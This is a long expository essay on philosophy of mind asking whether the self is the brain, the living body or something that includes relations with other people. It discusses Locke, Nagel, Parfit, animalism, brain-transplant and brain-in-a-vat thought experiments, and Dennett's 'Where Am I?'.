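# Is the self the brain, or does it include the body and other people?

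## What the question asks

In philosophy and the sciences of mind, the self is whatever "I" refers to when a person thinks or speaks about themselves. Some philosophers and neuroscientists hold that the self is the brain, or part of the brain. Others hold that it is the whole living body, and still others that it includes a person's relations with other people. An older view, that the self is an immaterial soul, has lost most of its support among philosophers, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that many people still find it natural to think of themselves as distinct from their bodies.

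Suppose someone is thirsty, sees a cup of tea and reaches for it. On the brain view, light from the cup strikes the eyes, signals travel to the brain, the brain computes where the cup is, and commands go down the spinal cord to the arm muscles. On this view, the "I" in "I reached for the cup" refers to the brain or some part of it, and the body supplies the brain's input and carries out its commands.

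On the bodily view, "I" refers to the animal that reaches. The animal is thirsty because its tissues are short of water, it shifts its weight as it extends its arm, and its fingers begin to open before they touch anything. Its brain is one of the organs involved.

A defender of the social view would say that both accounts leave out the person's relations with other people. The person who is reaching learned from others what cups are for and whose tea one may drink, and learned to say "I" while others addressed them as "you". On the social view, relations like these are part of what makes someone a self.

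All three parties could accept the same film of the event, brain recording and family history. They disagree about what the word "I" refers to, and more detail about the reaching will not settle that.

### Self, sense of self, person and organism

The word "self" is used in unusually many ways. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one academic exchange at the end of the twentieth century involved roughly 26 notions of self, and a later taxonomy listed 80 phenomena under the term. The philosopher Eric Olson proposed giving up the word, but Rau (2016) rejects this proposal in *The Author, Not the Tale*. Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish between the self, the sense of self, the person and the human organism.

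The sense of self is the experience of being someone. *Full body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood* (Blanke and Metzinger, 2009) describes its simplest form as the experience of being a single, distinct entity that has a body and a place in space and time, and that can control itself and direct its attention. This experience can be misleading, as when a dreamer seems to be standing in a house that burned down years ago. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry, much research on "the self" is really research on mental representations, such as the brain's model of the organism in its surroundings or the beliefs that make up a person's self-concept.

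The standard definition of a person comes from Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, which describes "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same thing at different times and places. A human organism is an animal of a certain species. Locke held that it stays the same animal as long as one life continues in one organised body, even as its matter changes, much as an oak remains the same oak from sapling to great tree. He separated the two ideas with a story about a parrot in Brazil that reportedly answered questions sensibly. If the story were true, he thought, people would call the bird a very intelligent parrot, not a man, while a human being who never showed more reason than a parrot would still be a man.

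The self might be the person, the organism, the brain or something else, so it needs its own word. Rau argues that questions about the self come before questions about personal identity, whereas Locke used "self" and "person" for the same thing.

These distinctions show that the self is not necessarily the brain just because the brain produces the sense of self, though people often reason this way. A camera can produce a photograph of a house without being the house, and the brain helps produce the thirsty person's experience of the cup without being the cup.

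People have drawn different conclusions from this premise. According to Northoff (2013), in *Brain and self*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger holds that the brain builds a model of the body and of its own activity. People cannot experience this model as neural activity, so they suppose that some entity underlies it. Metzinger concludes that there is no such entity and that selves do not exist. Rau also starts from the brain's capacities to monitor and represent itself, but concludes that the self does exist and is the system of those capacities, with one such system in each brain.

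Getting from the premise to the brain view requires a further assumption, for instance that the self is whatever has the experiences and that the brain alone has them. A defender of the bodily view would accept the first claim and deny the second. The rival views also need a further assumption, because evidence that posture or upbringing alters someone's sense of self is not yet evidence that the self is a body or depends for its nature on other people.

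### Identity, constitution, cause and supervenience

Four relations recur in the arguments, and identity is the strictest. If A is identical to B, every property of one is a property of the other. For example, if the woman who runs the bakery is the mayor, then the baker's height and debts are also the mayor's. Taken literally, "the self is the brain" is an identity claim, so it implies that a grown man weighs about 1.4 kilograms. A defender of the brain view has to accept this or explain it away.

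Constitution is the relation of being part of what a thing is, as eggs are part of a cake. Causal dependence is weaker. The cake also depends on the oven that baked it, but the oven is not part of the cake.

One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ without a difference in the second. The score of a football match supervenes on the goals, because two matches cannot have different scores unless they had different goals. But two matches can end 2–1 with quite different goals, so the score is not the same thing as any particular set of goals. Similarly, even if a person's mental life could never differ without some difference in the brain, it would not follow that the person is a brain.

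Most of the dispute about the self is over which things are part of it and which only cause or sustain it. All sides accept that a brain needs blood and oxygen, and that children learn to speak from other people. Defenders of the brain view count these as causes that make a self possible and keep it going. Defenders of the bodily and social views count some of them as parts of the self. Showing that the self depends on something, however heavily, doesn't settle whether that thing is a part or a cause.

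In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two interact. The metal strip in a thermostat, for example, expands and contracts with the temperature of the room, but its expansion does not extend into the room. Adams and Aizawa were writing about cognition, and arguing against philosophers who think that a calculation done with pencil and paper takes place partly in the pencil and paper. Their warning also applies to arguments about the self, whether they conclude that the self is the brain or that it includes the body or other people. A brain injury can change someone profoundly, which shows that the person depends on the brain but not that the person is only the brain.

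Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed a test for constituents in 2007. A part is a constituent of a mechanism if altering the part alters what the whole does, and altering what the whole does alters the part. For example, blood flow in the brain rises while someone performs a mental task, but Craver argued that the rise is not a component of the performance, because preventing it would not prevent the performance.

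In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) explain why a clean test is impossible. Such a test has to change the whole and affect the part only by way of the whole. But the whole cannot change what it does unless its parts change what they do, so anything that changes the whole changes some part directly. Craver and colleagues offered a replacement in 2021 that can identify constituents but cannot rule anything out. For example, removing one kidney may have no effect on how the blood is regulated, because the other compensates, though both are components of the system that regulates it. Baumgartner and Casini defend a different theory, so how to tell what counts as a component is unsettled even for kidneys. The question is harder for the self, because the disputants do not agree on what the whole is.

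Some philosophers doubt that the line is as sharp as the cake example suggests. *Dissolving the Causal-Constitution Fallacy* presents the idea that constitution can take place over time, in which case a thing's history might be part of what it is. *Diachronic Constitution and Extended Consciousness* applies this idea to culture. In its example, Eva is at home in Poland, while her double has moved to Vancouver and is suffering from culture shock. Their brains are assumed to make the same predictions about what they will perceive, yet their experiences differ, and the paper attributes this difference to the cultural world around each of them. The standard reply is that culture is only a background condition for processes inside the head. The example also seems to assume a good deal, since an opponent would expect culture shock to show up as a difference in what the two brains predict.

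A feature can be part of one self without being necessary for every self. Gallagher (2013), in *A Pattern Theory of Self*, treats a self as a pattern of bodily, experiential, emotional, social, cognitive and narrative features, along with possessions and circumstances. Gallagher borrows a definition of "constitutive" from work on emotion. A feature is constitutive if it belongs to at least one minimally sufficient set, which is a set of features that is enough for a self but would not be enough if any one of them were missing.

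Locke had similarly argued that a man's hand is part of himself while he feels its heat and cold, but that once it is cut off, it is no more part of him than any other piece of matter, and he is still the same person. The fact that people survive amputations is therefore a poor argument against the bodily view. Gallagher's list collects the features of a self that various theories propose. Which features are necessary depends on the particular theory, so the list does not decide between the three views.

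### The minimal self and the narrative self

The minimal self is the basic awareness of an experience as one's own, before any reflection or life story. Someone who burns their tongue on hot tea feels the pain as theirs without having to work out whose it is. The narrative self is the self as described in the story a person tells about their life, including where they grew up, why they left and what they regret. The review *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000), also by Gallagher, describes the minimal self as having no extension in time and the narrative self as involving continuity over time. It further divides the minimal self into a sense of ownership and a sense of agency. When a passer-by knocks someone's arm, that person feels that the moving arm is theirs, but not that they moved it.

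The minimal self seems at first to support the brain view, because a moment's awareness seems to need only what is happening in the head at that moment. The narrative self seems to support the social view, because a life story needs a language, other characters, and usually listeners who may dispute it.

Neither pairing is secure. Northoff describes the minimal self as supposedly based on the body and its physiological processes, which suits the bodily view at least as well. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, whom Gallagher cites, stresses that the brain generates the stories, so a defender of the brain view can claim the narrative self too. Rau objects more fundamentally to building a self out of narrative, because a story needs an author who already has the capacities to tell it. That objection seems right against the claim that selves are nothing but stories, but it has less force against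 the claim that telling and hearing stories changes a self that already exists.

### From the soul to the brain

In the seventeenth century, René Descartes reasoned that because he was aware of his own thinking, he must exist as a thinking thing. He could conceive of himself without his body, so he concluded that he and his body were distinct. The soul still had to act on the body somewhere, and Vidal (2011) recounts in *O sujeito cerebral* that Descartes chose the pineal gland because it is single, while the sense organs come in pairs. Locke left open what the thinking thing consists of. In *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to the second edition of his *Essay* in 1694, he imagined the soul of a prince entering the body of a cobbler and bringing the prince's memories with it. Locke thought everyone would see that the result is the same person as the prince, though not the same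 man. He also argued that if someone's consciousness went with a severed little finger, the finger would be the person, and the self would have nothing to do with the rest of the body.

Vidal argues that the brain view grew out of this philosophy, not neuroscience. If being a person is a matter of consciousness and memory, the brain begins to look like the only part of the body a person needs. The Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet wrote in 1760 that if the soul of a Huron, a member of a North American people, could inherit the brain of the French philosopher Montesquieu, Montesquieu would go on creating. Bonnet still believed in the soul and held that it is always the soul that senses, as a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes. Others later dropped the soul and gave its role to the brain. Nineteenth-century anatomists tied mental functions to regions of the brain, and from the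 1960s philosophers argued about imaginary brain transplants. Ortega and Vidal, in *Mapping the cerebral subject in contemporary culture*, observe that in fiction the brain has taken on the soul's immortality, never ageing and moving from one young body to the next. Gazzaniga wrote that the transplant case makes it clear "that you are your brain", which Vidal and Ortega, in *Being Brains* (2017), called "a profession of faith". Their history shows that the idea came before most of the evidence for it, but this does not make the idea false.

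### Two practical questions

The answer matters partly because it affects how people can know themselves. A man who wonders whether he is still angry with his brother can think it over, notice that his jaw tightens when his brother telephones, or ask his wife. If he is his brain, the tight jaw is a symptom of something happening in his brain, and a good enough scanner might one day be more reliable than any of these methods. If he is a living body, the tight jaw may be part of the anger itself. If his relations with others are part of what he is, his wife may know some of it before he does.

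The second practical question is what it means to be estranged from oneself, which philosophers call alienation. A person can be estranged in this way only from something that is properly their own, and the three views disagree about what that includes.

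## The argument that the self is the brain

### Three versions of the view

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel stated the brain view as "I am my brain" in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Northoff and Wagner, in *Personal Identity and Brain Identity*, explain that he meant this as a hypothesis and compared it with the discovery of what gold is. People used the word "gold" for the element with atomic number 79 long before anyone knew about atomic structure. Nagel thought that people are in a similar position with the word "I". They know what it is like to be themselves but not what sort of thing they are, and they may have to learn that from science. He thought that whatever "I" refers to must be something that other people can observe and keep track of, and must also be what has the person's experiences. He considered the brain the likeliest candidate, since he could lose everything except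 his working brain and still be himself. But he thought a physical description of the brain would be incomplete, because the brain also has mental properties, such as the experience of tasting chocolate, that nobody could find by cutting it open.

*Can the Self Be a Brain?* (Schwerin, 2015) reconstructs a more explicit argument from an unpublished draft by Nagel. Its first premise is that "I" refers to whatever makes it possible for Nagel to identify himself and his mental states at different times. His brain, in certain states, makes this possible. So when he says "I", he refers to his brain, whatever he intends to refer to. The British philosopher Derek Parfit replied in 1984 that the same words can refer to different things in different sentences. Someone who calls a table a poor conductor of electricity is talking about its material, while someone who calls it beautiful is talking about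 the table. Parfit thought that "I" might likewise refer to a person and not to the organ that explains the person's mental life, though he allowed that this did not refute Nagel. The first premise seems to be the weak point in Nagel's argument, since an engine makes it possible for a car to move, but "my car" does not refer to the engine.

McMahan (2007), in *Killing Embryos for Stem Cell Research*, argues that a human organism is conscious only because it has a conscious part, and that "we are that part". He calls this part an embodied mind. According to Northoff and Wagner, an embodied mind survives as long as the brain regions that produce consciousness survive undivided and could still work, even if memories, beliefs and character are all lost. A woman with Alzheimer's disease is therefore the same person until the disease destroys her capacity for consciousness. If her body then lives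 on in a vegetative state, the organism is alive but she no longer exists. McMahan thinks that each person begins to exist between 22 and 28 weeks after conception, when neurons in the foetus's cortex form connections. He uses this account to defend research on embryos, since it implies that nobody was ever an early embryo.

Parfit came to a similar view in 2012. *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings* (Olson 2015) divides it into three claims: every thinking organism contains exactly one thing that thinks in its own right, this thing is a part of the organism, and it is the person. The organism thinks only because it has this part, much as a locomotive is powerful because it has a powerful engine. Parfit gave psychology a larger role than McMahan does. He held that a future person is you if that person alone has memories, beliefs and character continuous with yours, and has them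 because enough of your brain still exists. Someone who has neither this unique continuity nor enough of your brain is not you. If someone has only one of the two, there is no answer to whether that person is you. Suppose the woman with Alzheimer's is still conscious but has lost every psychological link with her earlier life. On McMahan's account she has survived, while on Parfit's there is no answer to whether she has.

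If the self is the brain, a grown man weighs no more than his brain. Parfit answered this oddity by pointing out that people already speak loosely about themselves. A man with mud on his trousers may say that he got splashed, and he can likewise say that he weighs 80 kilograms, because his body does. The view also implies that hardly anyone has ever seen another person. Olson thinks that such oddities would be minor drawbacks, and he objects to the view on other grounds.

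### The transplant argument

Most defenders of the brain view appeal to an imaginary operation. In 1963 the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker described a case in which surgeons put the brain of a Mr Brown into the body of a Mr Robinson. The man who wakes up is "Brownson". According to *Sameness and the self*, philosophers and other people usually judge that Brownson is Brown. In 1969 the philosopher Roland Puccetti turned this judgement into a general rule that a person goes wherever the brain goes. As an argument for the brain view, it runs as follows:

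1. If Brown's brain moves into Robinson's body and goes on working, the person who wakes up is Brown.
2. The animal that Brown used to see in the mirror does not move. It stays behind with an empty skull.
3. So Brown is not that animal.
4. The only part of the animal that moved is the brain.
5. So Brown is his brain.

Steps 1 and 2 support step 3, because if Brown were the animal, he would be wherever it is. But step 5 does not follow from the others, because one thing can go wherever another goes without being that thing, as a swarm of bees goes where its queen goes. Brown might be a whole human being who can survive being reduced to a brain, as a felled tree can survive as a stump and grow back. Or he might be whatever has a certain series of memories and plans, which his brain preserves without being Brown.

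Getting from "Brown goes with his brain" to "Brown is his brain" requires a further premise. One sufficient premise is what Olson calls thinking-subject minimalism, the principle that a thinker consists of all and only the things directly involved in its thinking. Brown's feet are not directly involved in his thinking, so on this principle they were never part of him. If only his brain is directly involved, he is his brain. But anyone who accepts the principle hardly needs the transplant case to reach this conclusion, since the principle applies equally to people who never have surgery.

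Animalists, who hold that people are animals, reject step 1. They say the surgeons have moved an organ from one animal to another, as in a liver transplant, so Brownson is Robinson with a new brain and is wrong when he says that he is Brown. An animalist may add that people resist this conclusion only because, in real life, anyone with Brown's memories and character has Brown's body too. Parfit replied that one could defend any theory this way, even the theory that a person is whoever has the same fingerprints. That reply seems right, because the transplant is a useful test only insofar as it separates things that usually go together.

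Other critics doubt that people's judgements about these stories are stable. Northoff and Wagner cite the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who showed in 1970 that slight changes to the story can change people's judgements. In one version, a man learns that tomorrow someone will replace his memories and character with another man's and then torture him. He would probably still dread the torture, which suggests that he expects to stay with his body. But his brain stays with his body too, so his dread counts against tying a person to memories, not against the brain view.

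The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes complained in 1988 that such stories leave out too much detail to support any conclusion. Improbable Research's *Brain transplants* (2011) quotes a similar worry from the philosopher Stephen Burwood. In *Are We Our Brains?* (2009), Burwood observed that lawyers would demand a fixed answer about who survives a brain transplant, and asked what people would say if the donor body were of a different sex. McMahan's version uses the body of an identical twin, which makes the story easier to accept but also hides any effect the body has on our judgement about who survives.

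*Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* points out that a brain moved to a different body would not keep quite the same psychology, because the body influences how a person thinks. This objection is weak as it stands, because puberty and paralysis also change how people think, and nobody supposes that they replace one person with another. A writer on OUPblog goes further, arguing that consciousness and thought are spread through the living body, so nobody could undergo a sudden body transplant and remain the same person. That would undermine step 1, but it needs evidence that the body is part of the mind and does not merely influence it.

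McGee (2016), in *We Are Human Beings*, objects to any use of imaginary surgery. He argues that the ordinary concept of a person combines a continuing body with a continuing mental life, and police who doubt someone's identity check fingerprints. When people say that Brown has moved, they are proposing a new use of "person" for a world in which body and mental life can be separated. Other imaginary cases would suggest other changes to how the word is used. Some patients with severe epilepsy survive the removal of half of the brain. McGee imagines that surgeons put the other half into another head, so that two people wake up, each with enough of the brain to be conscious. They cannot both be the patient, because they are two different people. McMahan requires the brain regions that produce consciousness to survive undivided, so on his account neither is the patient. Yet if the surgeons had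 thrown the second half away, the first person would have been the patient, and it is strange that someone's survival should depend on what happens in another person's skull.

McMahan's second argument doesn't rely on imaginary surgery. Some conjoined twins have two heads on what looks like a single body, and McMahan counts them as two people but one organism. The twins can't both be the organism, because they would then be one person, and neither has a better claim to be it than the other. So neither twin is an organism, and if the twins are the same kind of thing as everyone else, no person is an organism.

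McGee replies that at least one pair of conjoined twins, the Americans Abigail and Brittany Hensel, are two organisms, not one. Each has her own heart, stomach and spine, they have three lungs between them, and each controls and feels one side of the body. He thinks they are organisms that have not fully separated, like squares in an unbroken bar of chocolate. This is a good answer for the Hensels, but it would be less convincing for twins who shared everything below the neck. McGee says only that people might decide to call such twins one person with two heads, which would be hard to accept if the two heads disagreed with each other.

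### Dennett's brain in Houston

A brain transplant moves the brain, the memories, the view from the eyes and the control of the limbs to the new body together, so it cannot show which of them the person follows. Dennett's 1978 story *Where Am I?* separates them. The narrator agrees to recover a warhead stuck a mile under Tulsa that gives off radiation harmful only to brains. Surgeons therefore remove his brain, keep it alive in a vat in Houston and replace every severed nerve with a radio link. He names his brain Yorick and the rest of his body Hamlet. When he recovers, he looks at Yorick through the glass and tries to think of himself as floating in the fluid, with his own eyes staring at him, but he can't, because it seems to him that he is outside the vat.

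Dennett first considers the idea that he is wherever his body, Hamlet, is, but rejects it because in brain-transplant cases the person seems to go with the brain. If he is instead wherever his brain, Yorick, is, it is odd to say that he is about to go to lunch, since Yorick is not going anywhere. He also imagines that he robs a bank in California and Texas punishes him by locking up Yorick. If Hamlet could still take a boat to Rio, he would consider himself a free man. Perhaps, then, he is at the place from which he seems to see and act. But people can be wrong about where they are in this sense. Workers who handle dangerous materials with mechanical arms may feel as if they were inside the sealed chamber, though they know they have not gone in.

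A defender of the brain view can accept all these details and still say that the narrator is in Houston. His impression of being somewhere else belongs to his sense of self, which can mislead him. The next part of the story fits this reading. While he is underground, the radio links fail one after another. He loses his hearing, his voice and his sight, and when the last link breaks he finds himself disembodied in Houston. If he had been under Tulsa until then, he would have travelled several hundred miles at the speed of light without increasing in mass. The narrator jokingly offers this as a proof that the soul is immaterial. It is simpler to suppose that he was in Houston all along.

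However, this reading weakens the transplant argument, which starts from a strong impression that Brown has gone to Robinson's body. Readers have about as strong an impression that the narrator is under Tulsa, holding a cutting torch, but a defender of the brain view has to dismiss it. One could reply that people are reliable about who someone is but not about where he is, but the transplant argument relies on both judgements together. For a while, the narrator concludes that he is in both places, like a man with one foot in Connecticut and the other in Rhode Island. That answer fits the bodily view, on which he is a human being whose brain is in one state and whose hands are in another.

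Later the technicians connect Yorick to a new body and reveal that they have also been running a computer copy of Yorick, called Hubert, on the same incoming signals. A switch passes control of the body from one to the other, and the narrator feels no difference when he flips it. *What Am I?*, a book chapter about the story, observes that no single object in it seems to be the narrator, even though the reader knows where every brain and body is. But the narrator's failure to notice a difference proves little, because a perfect copy that took over would report no break whether or not it was the same person. At the end of the story the two diverge, and the one that regains control complains of having spent two weeks unable to control the body. By then two thinkers share one body, and a defender of the brain view could say that there were two from the moment the technicians started Hubert.

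### Two thinkers in one chair

Animalism is a form of the bodily view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, animalists hold that each person is an animal, not merely that a person has an animal body or that an animal makes up a person as bronze makes up a statue. Pruss (2007), in *Animalism and Brains*, points out that people have the hair, milk and inner ear bones of mammals, and that mammals are animals.

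The philosophers Eric Olson and Paul Snowdon did much to make animalism prominent, and its best-known argument involves counting thinkers. Suppose a woman is sitting in a chair and wondering what she is. There is a human animal in the chair with a working brain, so presumably it is wondering too. If she is the animal, there is one thinker in the chair, but if she is her brain, there are two with all the same thoughts. Olson argues that she could then never find out which one she was, since the other would have the same evidence and reach the same conclusion. The obvious way to avoid this is to accept that she is the animal.

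She could instead deny that the animal thinks. Olson finds this hard to believe, because nothing seems to stop a healthy human animal from using its brain to think. If it can't think, then unless there is some other obstacle, being alive must itself rule out being conscious.

Parfit replied that the animal thinks only in a derivative sense, by having a part that thinks. An animal digests food by having a stomach that digests it, and nobody concludes that there are two digesters. The woman can also know which thinker she is, because when she thinks "I", the word refers to whatever is directly thinking that thought, which is the thinking part.

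The philosopher Mark Johnston raised a problem for animalists that seems to favour Parfit. Suppose that surgeons remove the woman's brain and keep it alive and thinking in a vat. It would then be a person by Locke's definition, but no more an animal than a kidney awaiting transplant is. Philosophers call it a remnant person. An animalist has to explain where this person came from. If it existed before the operation, there were already two people in the chair. If it did not, the surgeons created a new person just by cutting tissue away, which is hard to believe. Parfit's view avoids the problem because the remnant person is the woman, who has moved from her head to the vat.

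By the same reasoning, the two-thinkers problem also counts against animalism. If the brain would think in the vat, it presumably thinks in the head too, since the tissue around it surely does not prevent it from thinking. There would then be two thinkers, the animal and its brain. Olson admits that these are hard problems for animalists. An animalist could say that the brain in the vat is the original animal, reduced to one organ. Parfit answered that this gives up what was distinctive about animalism, because the animal would then survive under the same conditions as the self does on the brain view.

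Olson's case against Parfit focuses on the claim that some part of the animal does the thinking. He asks why that part should be the brain and not the head, or the whole animal. The only answer he can find is thinking-subject minimalism, the principle that a thinker has only the parts directly involved in its thinking. He argues that this principle would apply to more than thinking. If having feet means that an animal cannot strictly think, then having parts that play no role in walking means that it cannot strictly walk. One part of the animal would walk, another would eat and another would talk, and the person would only give them orders, much like Descartes's soul in charge of a body.

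The meaning of "directly involved" is also unclear. Nobody can think without the blood the heart supplies, yet minimalism has to count the heart as only indirectly involved. The replacement for Craver's test for constituents cannot settle the matter, because it cannot rule anything out, including the heart. Olson thinks that even a clear line would prove too much. Some neurons are involved when a man pictures a face and others when he tries to remember a name. By the same principle, one part of him would do the picturing and a different part the remembering, and there would be no single thinker to be the person.

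A brain exists for months before birth without supporting any thought, and it can be preserved in formaldehyde after death. If a person is their brain, they were once wholly unconscious and could still exist as a preserved brain after death. Parfit's criterion does not allow this, so Olson suggests that Parfit needs something that occupies the same space as the brain but stops existing when the capacity for thought does. He calls it the functioning brain. But the ordinary brain would still be there, made of the same matter and apparently thinking the same thoughts, so there would again be two thinkers. Someone who believes they are literally their brain can avoid this problem by accepting that a person can exist as a preserved brain. That view is consistent, but it means that continuing to exist is not always worth caring about.

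### Does a brain think?

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker deny that it makes sense to say a brain can think, an idea that both sides of this dispute take seriously. They start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can see, hear or be conscious. People learn to use the word "sees" for creatures that look around, follow a moving object and bump into things in the dark, and a brain does none of these things. Bennett and Hacker argue that the word has a meaning only when applied to the whole creature. Similarly, an aeroplane needs its engines to fly, but the engines themselves do not fly. They call applying such a word to a part the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

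Schwerin tries out a related argument against Nagel. On this argument, words belong to families, and if one word in a family can sensibly apply to a thing, so can the others. "Brain" belongs with "lung", "heart" and "left arm". Since "Nagel is a left arm" makes no sense, "Nagel is a brain" makes none either. Schwerin concedes that the argument is inconclusive, because these families may differ between communities and change over time. Another objection is that "Nagel is a left arm" may be false rather than senseless, since people understand it well enough to reject it.

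Markus Gabriel, a German philosopher, accepts that nobody can think without a brain but denies in *I Am Not a Brain* (2017) that people are therefore brains. He has compared the mind and the brain to cycling and a bicycle, since cycling requires a bicycle but is not one. Gabriel also holds that people are partly what they take themselves to be, and that their ideas about themselves have a history that brain science does not cover. His comparison shows that something can be necessary for a thing without being that thing, but it leaves open whether the brain is only necessary for the self, which Nagel would dispute.

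A defender of the brain view can reply that people have extended psychological words to new things before. They say that a computer remembers a password, and neuroscientists say that part of the brain recognises faces. In the essay *Brain and Self*, the philosopher Colin McGinn imagines a society in which brain transplants are common and brains sit in transparent domes. The brains have names, and some wear jewellery. He suggests it would be natural there to speak of brains as people.

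If "the brain thinks" means that the brain carries out the processes that enable a human being to think, it is true, but an animalist can accept it. The brain view requires the brain to think in the same sense as the woman in the chair does. McGinn's society shows that people could come to talk as if it did, but they might do so because of a discovery or merely because of a new convention. The way people talk now does not show that Bennett and Hacker are right either. Before anyone knew about chromosomes, it would have sounded absurd to say that a cell carries instructions for building an eye.

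The same word can sometimes apply to both a part and the whole. A stomach digests and so does the animal, but an aeroplane flies and its engine doesn't. The question is whether the brain itself thinks, as a stomach digests, or only the whole person does, as only the whole aeroplane flies. Working out a sum in silence seems more like digesting, since the rest of the body can stay almost still. Reaching for a cup while talking to a friend seems more like flying, since it involves moving the body.

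A detached brain that could send messages, like the one Parfit imagined dictating the rest of his unfinished book, would be the hardest case for Bennett and Hacker. Wittgenstein's remark allows for things that behave like a human being, and a brain that answered questions and lost its temper would come close. But even if such a brain would think, it may not follow that a brain in a head already does. A branch cut from a willow and planted can become a second tree, though it was not one while it was attached. An animalist could similarly say that a brain becomes a thinker only when it is no longer part of a larger thinker. The comparison is imperfect, because the branch has to grow roots first, while the brain is supposed to carry on thinking without a pause. Olson grants only for the sake of argument that a brain in a vat might do this.

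## Whether a brain could have the same experience without a body

Unlike Olson, many defenders of the brain view think it obvious that a brain could go on thinking in a vat. In the standard story, surgeons connect the brain to a computer, rather than to a distant body as in Dennett's version, and the computer sends it the signals that its body used to send. The person notices no difference. Philosophers have mostly used this story to ask how anyone can know that the world around them is real, and Hilary Putnam used it to ask what such a brain's thoughts would be about. The story is also an argument about what experience depends on. If the tea drinker's experience would stay the same after her body was gone, her body seems to have been only a cause of it.

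### The claim that nothing outside the brain is needed

The American philosopher Ned Block gave a precise version of this claim in 2005, in a review of a book by Alva Noë. Noë had argued that people perceive by using bodily skills, such as moving their heads to see round an object, and that a creature would need a body like ours to perceive as we do. Block replied that Noë had confused the causes of an experience with what constitutes it. He considered the smallest set of conditions that guarantees a given experience and concluded that "nothing outside the brain is part of it" (quoted in Thompson and Cosmelli, *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, 2011).

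Block holds that the cup, the eyes and the hand normally cause a certain brain state, but that the same state would produce the same experience however it came about. He applies this even to a brain formed by chance from randomly moving particles. Such a brain could have an experience that felt just like the tea drinker's experience of seeing her cup, though the experience would not represent her cup or anything else that hers represents.

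Thomas Metzinger similarly argues that a suitably stimulated brain in a vat could have exactly the experience that his reader is having while reading his book. He thinks that at any moment some brain activity is just enough for a person's whole experience, so the same activity would come with the same experience whatever happened outside the brain. Because he also thinks that selves do not exist, his position shows that someone can accept the vat argument without accepting that the self is the brain.

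### Building the vat

Thompson, a philosopher, and Cosmelli, a neuroscientist, defend an "enactive" view of consciousness, which holds that consciousness is part of how a whole organism regulates its own life and deals with its surroundings. They borrow a method from Dennett, who asked what it would take to fool a brain in a vat and treated this as an engineering question.

The brain first has to stay alive. It needs something like a skull to protect it and a fluid to float in. The fluid carries away waste, so something has to keep renewing it. The brain also needs blood or a good substitute, in a supply that changes with its activity. When a group of neurons becomes more active, the vessels around it bring it more blood, which is the change that many brain scanners detect. The vat would have to deliver extra oxygen and sugar to the right place at the right time. Thinking suffers quickly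 when the supply falters, as when someone stands up too fast and feels dizzy.

In a living person, other organs do much of this work. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, describe how the brain raises the level of sugar in the blood. It prompts the adrenal glands to release cortisol and adrenalin. The pancreas also releases less insulin, and muscle and fat take up less sugar, which leaves more for the brain. A vat would need something to do the work of the adrenal glands, pancreas, heart, lungs and kidneys.

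Thompson and Cosmelli argue that an operator at a panel beside the tank could not control all this. Much of the brain's activity starts within the brain, and its needs at any instant depend on that activity, so the supply has to respond to the brain directly. The brain in turn has to keep the pumps and filters working within the range it can survive, so brain and vat would regulate each other, as brain and body do.

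The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks this mutual regulation also produces the most basic feeling of being a self, because the brain constantly maps the state of the body it helps keep alive. If he is right, a brain kept in a vat without this regulation might have living neurons but no minimal self.

Even if a brain kept alive without a body is conscious, it can see a cup only if a device stimulates every fibre of its optic nerve just as light from the cup would. When the brain sends a command to move the eyes, the device has to shift the image to match, and when the brain sends a command to reach, the device has to supply the sight and feel of an arm reaching. Dennett argued that no computer could calculate all this fast enough, or store the right response to everything the brain might do, because the possibilities multiply too quickly. Every signal also disturbs the brain's chemistry,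 and the life-support system has to correct the disturbance at once. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the best solution, and probably the only one, is to give the brain artificial sense organs and limbs that it controls.

This conclusion about limbs is less secure than the earlier points because it depends on how fast computers can calculate. A future computer might simulate an arm well enough to stand in for a real one, and a defender of the bodily view would then have to say whether a simulated body counts as a body. Faster computers would not remove the need for a self-regulating supply, because a simulated pancreas cannot feed neurons.

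With all these parts in place, the vat keeps itself going, senses its surroundings and acts on them. Thompson and Cosmelli say that this makes it a substitute body, organised like a human body but made of different materials. They call this a null hypothesis, meaning an assumption to keep until someone refutes it. Nobody has refuted it, but since the vat has never been built, Block could just as well start from the opposite assumption.

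If they are right, some thought experiments about personal identity need to be described differently. Johnston's remnant person would be a brain with a new body, so the thought experiment would not show that a woman can survive as a brain alone. Dennett's brain in Houston would have two partial bodies, one that it moves by radio and another that feeds it.

### Unplugging the brain

In such thought experiments, as the philosopher Susan Hurley described them, we draw a boundary, in this case the skull, and change everything outside it while keeping everything inside the same. If the experience does not change, it supposedly depends only on what is inside. Hurley pointed out that this works only if the inside can be "unplugged" from one set of surroundings and plugged into another. A kettle passes this test because it works the same way in the kitchen and the office, but Thompson and Cosmelli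 argue that a brain does not. It will go through the same states only if something carries on the same exchanges with it, and on their account anything that could do so is another body.

Block's claim that experience supervenes on the brain could be true even if the brain fails Hurley's test. The tilt of a seesaw supervenes on the height of its left end, because the tilt cannot differ unless that height does. Yet the left end fails the test, because nobody can hold it still while moving the right end. Similarly, a person's experience might never differ without some difference in the brain, even if a brain can never go through the same states without a body.

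The height of a seesaw's left end is enough to fix its tilt, but a full explanation of the tilt has to mention the children at both ends. Hurley concluded that if brain and body cannot be unplugged from each other, the fact that experience supervenes on the brain does not support explaining it by the brain alone. Thompson and Cosmelli agree, and they present their own view mainly as a claim about how science should explain consciousness. The bodily view, that a living body is what has the experiences, also needs the premise that whatever the best explanation includes is part of the thing it explains. That premise is not true in general, since an oven helps explain a cake but is not part of it.

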